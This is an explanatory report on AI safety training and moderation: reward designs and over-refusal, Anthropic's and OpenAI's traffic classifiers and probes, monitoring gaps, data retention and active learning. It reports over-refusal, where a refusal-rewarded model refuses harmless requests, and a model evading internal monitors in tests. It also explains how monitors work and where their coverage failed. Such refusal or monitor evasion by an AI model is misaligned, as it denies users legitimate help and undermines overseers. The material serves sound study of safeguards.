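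The model's refusals maximized its reward, because a refusal earns 1 on any prompt and no answer can earn more. Training therefore gave it no reason to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The training set also contained no harmless prompts, but adding some would not have helped much with this reward, because refusing them would also have earned 1.

The problem barely showed up in ordinary capability tests, which contain few requests that sound dangerous. In non-thinking mode, the model trained only for safety scored 19.5% on competition mathematics, against 19.1% for the original model, and 42.0% on difficult science questions, against 41.7%. A developer who checked only safety and capability would have seen a near-perfect safety score, almost no loss of ability and no sign that the model had become useless for a large class of harmless requests.

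The hybrid reward largely solved this but gave up some of the safety gain. In non-thinking mode, the stricter judge rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe, compared with 0.3% for the safety-only model and 52.5% for the original. WildGuard rated only 1.9% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe, so the estimate of remaining harm depends heavily on the judge. In thinking mode, the hybrid reward also lowered the score on difficult science questions from 55.9% to 51.2%.

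A refusal rate of 5.3% is surprisingly low for this test set. It amounts to about 117 refusals, so the model must have answered at least 94% of the harmful prompts without refusing. Many of these answers were presumably safe alternatives or general information. But the hybrid reward penalises refusals to harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and a short refusal may be the best answer when someone asks for help with an attack.

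### Why "not flagged" is a poor definition of a good answer

An answer can avoid every category in a classifier's taxonomy and still be wrong, irrelevant or empty. Kim and colleagues point out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could earn the full reward by refusing, by remarking that cocktails are sweet or by saying nothing. In their early runs, which used only harmful prompts and the safety reward, the reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous prompts too.

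The classifier may also favour refusals more than their content justifies. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that guard models can treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, probably because refusals in their training data are nearly always labelled "harmless". A reward based on such a guard would further reinforce wording that sounds like a refusal.

One remedy is to add harmless prompts and reward the answers to them differently. Kim and colleagues kept the moderation score for harmful prompts and used a general preference model, which predicts what answers people would like, for harmless ones. They trained on 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. A larger harmful share made the model harder to attack but also more likely to refuse. Including harmless prompts that sound dangerous lowered the refusal rate without making the model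 less safe.

This works only if the developer sorts the prompts correctly before training, because the model earns full reward for refusing a harmless prompt that was labelled harmful. The preference model can also score polite refusals too highly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) addresses this by averaging two scores on harmless prompts, one from a helpfulness model and one from a language model that checks for refusals. The paper also defines a five-point scale of refusal, from a direct answer, through a partial answer with a safe alternative, to a lecture that rejects even harmless related requests. Qwen3Guard's yes-or-no refusal label can't make these distinctions.

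### Rewards built from written rules

Human rankings can also cause over-refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model trained on people's rankings of answers. After the first training run, it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. Too few of the rankings placed a needless refusal low, so the reward model had not learned to give such refusals low scores.

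The team wrote down what a good answer looks like for each kind of request. The model was supposed to refuse some requests briefly, refuse requests about self-harm more sympathetically, and comply with the rest. The team then broke these descriptions into simple true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", "the response is judgmental" and "the response complies with at least part of the request". Rules specified which combinations were ideal, less good or unacceptable.

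A language model acted as the grader and estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The total reward combined these estimates with an ordinary helpfulness score:

total reward = R(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the model's answer (the "completion") and R is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a number based on the grader's estimates, such as the probability that the answer is judgmental, and wᵢ is its weight.

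To find the weights, the team generated four answers of known quality for each prompt. For a harmful request, these might be an ideal refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer that complied. It then adjusted the weights to minimise the average of

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

over all pairs. The loss is 0 when the better answer wins by at least 1 point, and it grows as the worse answer catches up. With only about 20 weights for each kind of request, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team labelled just 518 answers by hand, which it used to improve the grader's instructions.

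In the example of the neighbour, the rules would require compliance, so the refusal would lose points and the polite note would gain them, a difference that a harm score can't represent.

The system also used a moderation classifier, though not to supply the reward. Mu and colleagues trained one similar to OpenAI's Moderation API and used it to find and label training prompts and to check that the generated answers contained what they were supposed to. Its mistakes could still affect what the model learned, because if the classifier labels a harmless prompt as one to refuse, the rules will reward a well-written refusal.

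Human evaluators compared three versions of the model on 353 prompts. The version trained only to be helpful answered 98.1% of the harmless requests, but 6.4% of its answers were unsafe. The version trained on human safety rankings, after the team had corrected the data, gave no unsafe answers but answered only 84.7% of the harmless requests. The version trained with rule-based rewards avoided most of this over-refusal, answering 97.0% of the harmless requests, but 2.7% of its answers were unsafe.

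The quality of the grader also mattered. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. With smaller graders, the trained model stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. A developer who uses a smaller grader to save money could therefore miss the extra refusals by testing only for safety.

### Rewarding safety and helpfulness together

Written rules of this kind still depend on deciding whether to refuse a request, and the request's wording can change that decision. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material remotely. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

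OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, focuses on what the answer contains. The company changed its policy on wrongdoing to match, so the test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, not whether the user wants advice on breaking the law. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms, but it should still refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building.

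Training begins with examples of three kinds of answer: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A separate model with access to the policy removes unsafe examples. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where s is a safety score and h is a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation gets an s of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

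Because the scores are multiplied, an answer must be both helpful and safe to earn a high reward. If the developer added them, a helpful but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) and a safe but useless one (h = 0, s = 1) would each earn 1. With multiplication, both earn 0. In the example of the neighbour, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, while the polite note with h = 0.9 and s = 1 would earn 0.9.

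But multiplication also lets the model trade some safety for helpfulness. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.7. If the note full of insults scored 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, it would receive 0.2 and beat the refusal. The result depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers. The Qwen team's hybrid reward prevents this trade because its cap applies to every answer that Qwen3Guard labels unsafe.

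Yuan and colleagues compared their method with refusal training, using two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, their method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and did about as well as refusal training on clearly benign or malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit activities. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety information 2.

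Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the model trained with the new method. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model.

Unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous under the new method. On prompts about biological threats, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, so its safety training may not explain the whole difference, but the controlled comparison on general prompts showed a shift in the same direction. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), researchers are increasingly training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

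The safety scorer's false alarms still affect training when the reward is combined. If the scorer gives a harmless answer an s of 0, the reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. A scorer that reacted to the word "gay", as OpenAI's earlier moderation classifier did, would lower the reward for good answers about same-sex marriage, and the model could learn to be evasive about the subject even though the policy allows discussion of it.

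## How do classifiers monitor a deployed model's traffic?

Training makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so developers also check conversations after they release a model. Having a large model read every conversation would cost too much, as it would for a pre-training corpus, so Anthropic and OpenAI both run a cheap check on all the traffic and a more expensive one on whatever the first flags.

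### One conversation, from question to decision

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As the model writes an answer, a very small classifier called a probe repeatedly scores the exchange. Most exchanges stay below the probe's threshold and get no further checks. If an exchange goes above it, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the question together with the answer so far. The system combines the two scores and either lets the answer continue or stops it. For example, a pharmacology student's question about how nerve agents affect the body might well set off the probe, but the second classifier should clear it as ordinary coursework.

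A developer can also pass a flagged request to a weaker model. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests rerouted this way because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Opus 5 still handles requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the change helps patients and students more than professional biologists.

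Fable 5 also switched models for some requests about advanced AI development, at first without telling the user. After researchers objected, Anthropic made the switch visible and began giving developers a reason whenever it refused a flagged request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Users who don't know about a switch may blame the model for a poor answer, and they have no reason to report a false alarm.

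### Acting at once and looking back

Checking traffic immediately can prevent harm, but the check must be quick and often covers only an unfinished conversation. Later analysis can use larger models and compare many conversations, though by then the user has already received the answer. In 2025, alongside its blocking classifiers, Anthropic ran more powerful ones offline to look for attempts to get around the blocking. It also vetted some users by hand and let them use models without the blocking.

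Monitoring can lead to action against an account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company also reports child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which can find only images that have already been catalogued, and 2,018 (about 13%) came from a classifier for new material.

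A flag can also change how a model treats someone later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This could stop someone from spreading a harmful project over several innocent-looking requests. But a false alarm could affect a harmless user's later conversations as well as the one that caused it.

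OpenAI also monitors Astra itself for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. This monitoring takes a lot of compute. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to.

### How Anthropic's system changed

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. A constitution listed what the classifiers should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude used these rules to write training examples, and Anthropic added translated and restyled versions, along with harmless queries from a contractor.

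On 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute by 23.7% and refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant.

An answer can look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the question. It resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute. The team then reduced the compute by putting a smaller model in front of the exchange classifier, and reduced it further by replacing that smaller model with a probe.

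| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | Serious failures in adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, starting with a small model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

An attack counts as a serious failure if it draws detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. The final system's refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial in which the classifiers scored Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in the background.

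The final system uses about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from an earlier 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The last step saved compute, but the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues counted all refusals, some of which may have been correct.

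The testers found too few serious failures to rank the systems with confidence. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. The team also changed the questions and the testers' rewards partway through the series.

### Why the first check can raise false alarms

In the December trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. At that rate, it would send about 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the system would refuse about 500 of them. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, it would refuse all 55,000.

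A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, which the user need not notice. Anthropic can therefore set the probe's threshold low so that it misses fewer real violations. As in a two-stage corpus filter, the second classifier can't catch violations the probe misses. If the probe catches 98% of violations and the second classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the whole system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

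False alarms still use compute. If c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second and e the share of traffic that gets both, then

average cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

In the earlier two-stage version, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second model's compute, c₂, is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first check accounts for more than three-quarters of it. A probe uses almost no compute, so when it passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues reported for this step. Part of the fortyfold saving came from the newer second-stage classifier rather than from using two stages. That classifier alone cut compute to a third, partly through software improvements.

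### How a probe turns activations into a score

A probe is so cheap because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. At each token, it calculates

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

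Training the probe is harder than running it because each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange may start with an ordinary greeting, and if training treated every token in it as harmful, the probe would learn to score greetings as harmful.

The team made two changes to deal with this. It averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't cause a flag. It also gave more weight in training to the places where this average was high:

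wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged raw score at token t, the sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the greeting a low score with almost no penalty, because the greeting has little weight. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

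The probe would still be a poor judge on its own, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But it also made different mistakes from them. On about 7,000 exchanges from adversarial testing, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's than those of another separate classifier did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. For an exchange that reaches the second stage, the system therefore uses both raw scores:

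final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In earlier tests, a combination of this kind let through fewer attacks than either classifier alone. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same data they reported results on.

A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a developer needs a separate probe for each model it deploys. A text classifier can monitor several models, but any weakness in it then affects the monitoring of all of them.

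### OpenAI's slower check

OpenAI's more compute-intensive check is an internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, and reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the content. The company's two open gpt-oss-safeguard models, the larger of which is gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, work the same way.

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner model takes too much time and compute to run on everything. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner should assess. In some cases, OpenAI lets the conversation continue during the assessment and intervenes if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. The user doesn't have to wait, but may see part of a harmful answer before OpenAI stops it.

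OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of the cases right, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 46.3% and GPT-5 in its thinking mode 43.2%. The scores look low partly because the test is strict. If a model was right about each of ten policies 94% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every label right in only about 54% of cases. On the public test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation research, Safety Reasoner had an F1 score of 82.8% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 82.9%.

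OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggested training one for more complex risks. One likely reason is that labelled examples show how people decided borderline cases that the written policy doesn't settle. A reasoning model is most useful when a policy is new or changes often, because few labels exist for the current version. Once a policy is stable, a trained classifier may be cheaper and more accurate, but someone has to find and label the examples.

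### What synthetic tests missed about nuclear conversations

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, the agency provided a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test it. The NNSA then checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels.

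The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in the test set and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since all its errors were misses, the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 / 5.2). The test set therefore differed greatly from real traffic on Anthropic's service, where the company describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare.

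The absence of false alarms is also only weak evidence of a low false positive rate. If the set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false positive rate of 3.7% would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. A 3.7% rate would be far too high for a service with millions of harmless conversations.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. The synthetic examples had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and these conversations fell in between.

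Anthropic corrected the mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, in which a system reviews many flagged conversations together. This allows comparisons that aren't possible in an immediate check on a single conversation. For example, one person's questions about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious on their own, but if many people ask similar questions in the same week, they are more likely responding to the news.

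The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts that Anthropic's adversarial testers sent as part of their routine work. The testers didn't know that the company had deployed it. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real conversations, but its account gives no precision or recall figures for those conversations.

### When nobody was monitoring

Even an accurate classifier can only monitor the traffic that reaches it. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi (2026) gives the same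 figures in *Anthropic Risk Report* and attributes them to section 4.5.8.2.2 of the company's report.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. With logging off, the traffic reached none of Anthropic's review systems. If only the blocking had failed, the company's later analysis might still have found the problem. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic had left their vetting to outside vendors, and later judged many of those vendors to have inadequate screening.

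After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people wrote on the platforms during those eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from contractors' adversarial testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the contractors' transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

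Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search supports that view but doesn't settle it, because staff checked whether Sonnet's flags were right but didn't measure how many harmful conversations it had missed.

Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report at the time had not considered these platforms.

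Anthropic learned of another problem from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic closed off the access the day it learned of it.

Both failures depended on which traffic the classifiers covered, which a recall test on a fixed set of prompts would not reveal. A developer also has to check that every route to a model is monitored, for example by comparing the number of exchanges the model handles with the number the classifiers score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards, as well as wider offline monitoring of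 the company's internal use.

### How long companies keep flagged conversations

A company can review old conversations only if it has kept them. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A version of the terms for organisations gave the same limits.

Users can opt out of having their chats train Anthropic's models, but the opt-out doesn't fully cover flagged conversations. According to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, Anthropic will still use them to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use flagged conversations to improve detection and enforcement, including by training models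 for its trust and safety team, but did not mention safety research in general.

A false alarm can therefore reduce a user's privacy even if it never interrupts the conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags a private chat about an illness, Anthropic may keep the chat longer and use it in ways the user had tried to refuse.

Business customers often want stronger protection, and some have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models in 2026. Its terms required it to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, with automated review by default, and then delete them unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. The company reversed this policy in September 2026 after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data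 Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

OpenAI had announced a different approach the month before. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI was testing with early customers. It looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while keeping the customer's zero-retention protections.

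Such a signal could be enough for OpenAI to investigate or suspend an account. It would be much less useful for improving the classifier, because staff who can't read a conversation can't label it or add it to the next round of training data.

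## How do flagged conversations become training data for the next classifier?

A flag is only a classifier's guess, so a flagged conversation is of little use for training until someone has checked whether the flag was right. People can read only a tiny fraction of the traffic. In active learning, the developer uses the current classifier to help choose what they read. Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's earlier moderation classifier this way, and OpenAI still refers developers to their paper for the details.

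### The loop, step by step

Each round has seven steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic.
2. Mask any personal information in it.
3. Score every item in every category with the latest classifier.
4. Choose items for labelling by three routes: at random from the whole sample, at random from the items that score above a threshold in a category, and from the items that score closest to 0.5 in a category.
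5. Combine the chosen items and rebalance them, using metadata attached to each one.
6. Have people label them according to the written taxonomy.
7. Add them to the training data, train a new classifier and start again.

The random route keeps part of the training data similar to real traffic, which is mostly harmless. It can also find violations that the classifier scored low, though it finds very few when violations are rare.

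The high-score route finds violations much faster. It also finds the classifier's most confident false alarms, which are especially useful for training. Classifiers usually train on a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. If an item scored 0.98 and is a violation, the loss is about 0.02, and the classifier learns almost nothing from it. If the item is harmless, p is 0.02 and the loss is about 3.9, so training changes the classifier much more.

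The classifier's predictions are least certain for items that score near 0.5. The loss on these items is about 0.69 whichever label they get, so nearly every label helps the classifier learn where the boundary lies. Markov and colleagues changed the mix of the three routes over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

The rebalancing step makes the chosen items more varied by setting each group's sampling weight in proportion to the square root of its size. Suppose the metadata records each item's app, and one app supplies 10,000 items while another supplies 100. The larger app then gets 10 times the weight of the smaller one, instead of 100 times.

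A developer also needs permission to use the traffic. According to Markov and colleagues, OpenAI obtained consent from the customers whose data it used and let them opt out. Sampling conversations at random is harder to reconcile with privacy than selecting those with high scores, because people have to read conversations that nothing has flagged. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set out rules in June 2026 for business customers who had previously had zero data retention. By default, no employee could read their stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log recorded each access. If reviewers usually read conversations only after a flag, they can correct false alarms in this traffic but will seldom see conversations the classifier should have flagged.

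Some of that traffic may now be even harder to obtain. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, eligible businesses can use some of its most capable models with zero retention until Anthropic introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in a cloud the customer controls.

### What three rounds of selection achieved

Markov and colleagues tested their selection rules by running the loop twice, once with all three routes and once with random selection alone. Both runs started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the team trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 items of production traffic, and labelled about 2,000 of them for the next round. Both runs ended with about 12,000 labelled examples and differed only in how the added examples were chosen.

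The table gives the share of chosen items that received each label. An item can have more than one.

| Label | Random selection | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
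| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% |

About 40% of the items chosen by the three routes were violations, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. If 0.09% of items involve self-harm, the 500,000 items scored in one round would include about 450 of them. Labelling 2,000 random items would find about 2 of these, while labelling 2,000 chosen by the three routes would find about 37, roughly twenty times as many. More than nine-tenths of the self-harm items would still go unlabelled.

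The extra violations found through the three routes improved the classifier, raising AUPRC on production traffic more than random selection did in every category. Markov and colleagues report an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories. AUPRC can't exceed 1, so a score can rise tenfold only if it starts at 0.1 or below.

The figures for rare categories are also uncertain because the team measured them on only about 5,500 items of production traffic. A random set of that size would contain about five cases of self-harm and one or two of threatening hate. Unless the team added more violations to the set, a single item could change those scores a lot. The finding that selection helped in all eight categories is more reliable than the size of the gain in any one of them.

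Because the selection oversamples violations, a developer can't measure prevalence directly from the labels. Pinterest's system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), also oversamples risky content, but its sampling method still allows an unbiased estimate.

### Why public datasets transferred poorly

A new classifier has no labelled traffic to learn from, so its first training data has to come from elsewhere. In a second experiment, Markov and colleagues trained classifiers on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic examples, and finally 60,000 labelled items from production traffic. They also tried domain adversarial training, which uses unlabelled traffic. The table gives AUPRC on production traffic.

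| Category | Public data | Public data, adversarial training | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
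| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Production data brought the largest gains in most categories, even though the team added fewer production examples than synthetic ones. One reason is that public datasets consist largely of short passages from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while the texts in OpenAI's traffic at the time were usually much longer and often contained prompts with several worked examples for the model to imitate. The classifier learned to give high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples in academic datasets were tweets.

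Public datasets also follow different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scores the same 8-billion-parameter guard model twice on each test set, once counting its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe and once counting them as safe. On OpenAI's public moderation set, the stricter reading gave an F1 of 68.8% and the looser one 81.3%. On Aegis, another public safety set, the stricter reading scored higher, at 91.4% compared with 76.0%. A classifier trained on both sets would get conflicting labels for borderline cases. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, combines data from many public sources and drops about 10% of it because the labels reflected inconsistent standards.

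Domain adversarial training tries to make a classifier ignore the differences between public text and production text. One part of the network, f, turns each text into a list of numbers. A second part, the critic d, tries to give the two kinds of text different average scores:

gap = | average of d(f(x)) over public text − average of d(f(x)) over production text |

The training minimises

classification loss + 0.01 × (the largest gap that the critic can find)

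To keep the gap small, f has to represent both kinds of text similarly. Training the critic requires the source of each text but not a label for whether it is harmful, so the team could use 100,000 unlabelled production items. The method helped in all eight categories when the only labels came from public data. Once the team had added labelled production data, the method made little difference to most categories and lowered the score for hate from 0.843 to 0.818. The method is therefore most useful early on, when a better classifier also helps the team pick better items for people to label.

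### Keeping the labels reliable

When instructions are vague, annotators rely on their own judgement, and the classifier learns from inconsistent labels. Markov and colleagues wrote detailed definitions with many examples and made the categories overlap as little as possible. They met regularly to discuss ambiguous cases and items on which the outside annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, then revised the instructions.

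An auditor learns little from a random sample of labels, because violations are so rare that an annotator who missed them all would still agree with the auditor on nearly every item. For each category, the team therefore audited 10 items that annotators had marked as violations and 10 that the classifier had scored above 0.5. It treated the auditor's labels as correct and calculated the annotators' F1.

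Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 marked items and finds 6 violations among the 10 high-scoring items. The annotators had marked 4 of those 6 violations and none of the other 4 items. In total, the annotators found 12 violations, raised 2 false alarms and missed 2 violations, so their F1 is 0.86. The team can use a low score in one category to decide which instructions to revise or which annotators to retrain. But this audit can't detect violations that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

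To find mistakes in the existing training data, the team periodically split it in half and trained a classifier on each half. Each classifier scored the half it had not seen, because a classifier can memorise a wrong label in its own training data. The team flagged every item whose label disagreed with the prediction and audited a random portion of these. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged items.

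The team also checked for words that the classifier relies on too heavily. They removed words or word fragments from training examples one at a time until the score dropped below 0.8, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the shortened examples were actually unsafe. The rest included stray full stops and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised.

Other developers let models do more of the relabelling. The Qwen team also split its data in half, but trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and examples on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The team used this method partly because its existing data, both human-labelled and synthetic, contained few controversial examples. In *Protect* (2025), a larger "teacher" model changed about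 21% of the original labels in a guard model's training data, mostly from harmful to harmless. That figure is a good estimate of the original labels' error rate only if the teacher was usually right.

Some teams have a model propose labels and people check them. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test set of 1,500 items based on a guard model's real workload. A language model proposed labels, three people annotated the items, and an inspector verified the results. Consistency checks were above 95%. This is very high for moderation, but if annotators can see a proposed label, they may agree partly because they all accept it.

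Disagreement over a label doesn't always mean a mistake. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which the researchers, amateurs and expert annotators agreed on only 14% of cases. They usually disagreed because the researchers saw hate speech where the annotators did not. A majority vote can discard the judgement of the minority group that the text is about. Labelling can also distress annotators. OpenAI's data suppliers had counsellors vet annotators beforehand, offered them mental health support and let them stop at any time.

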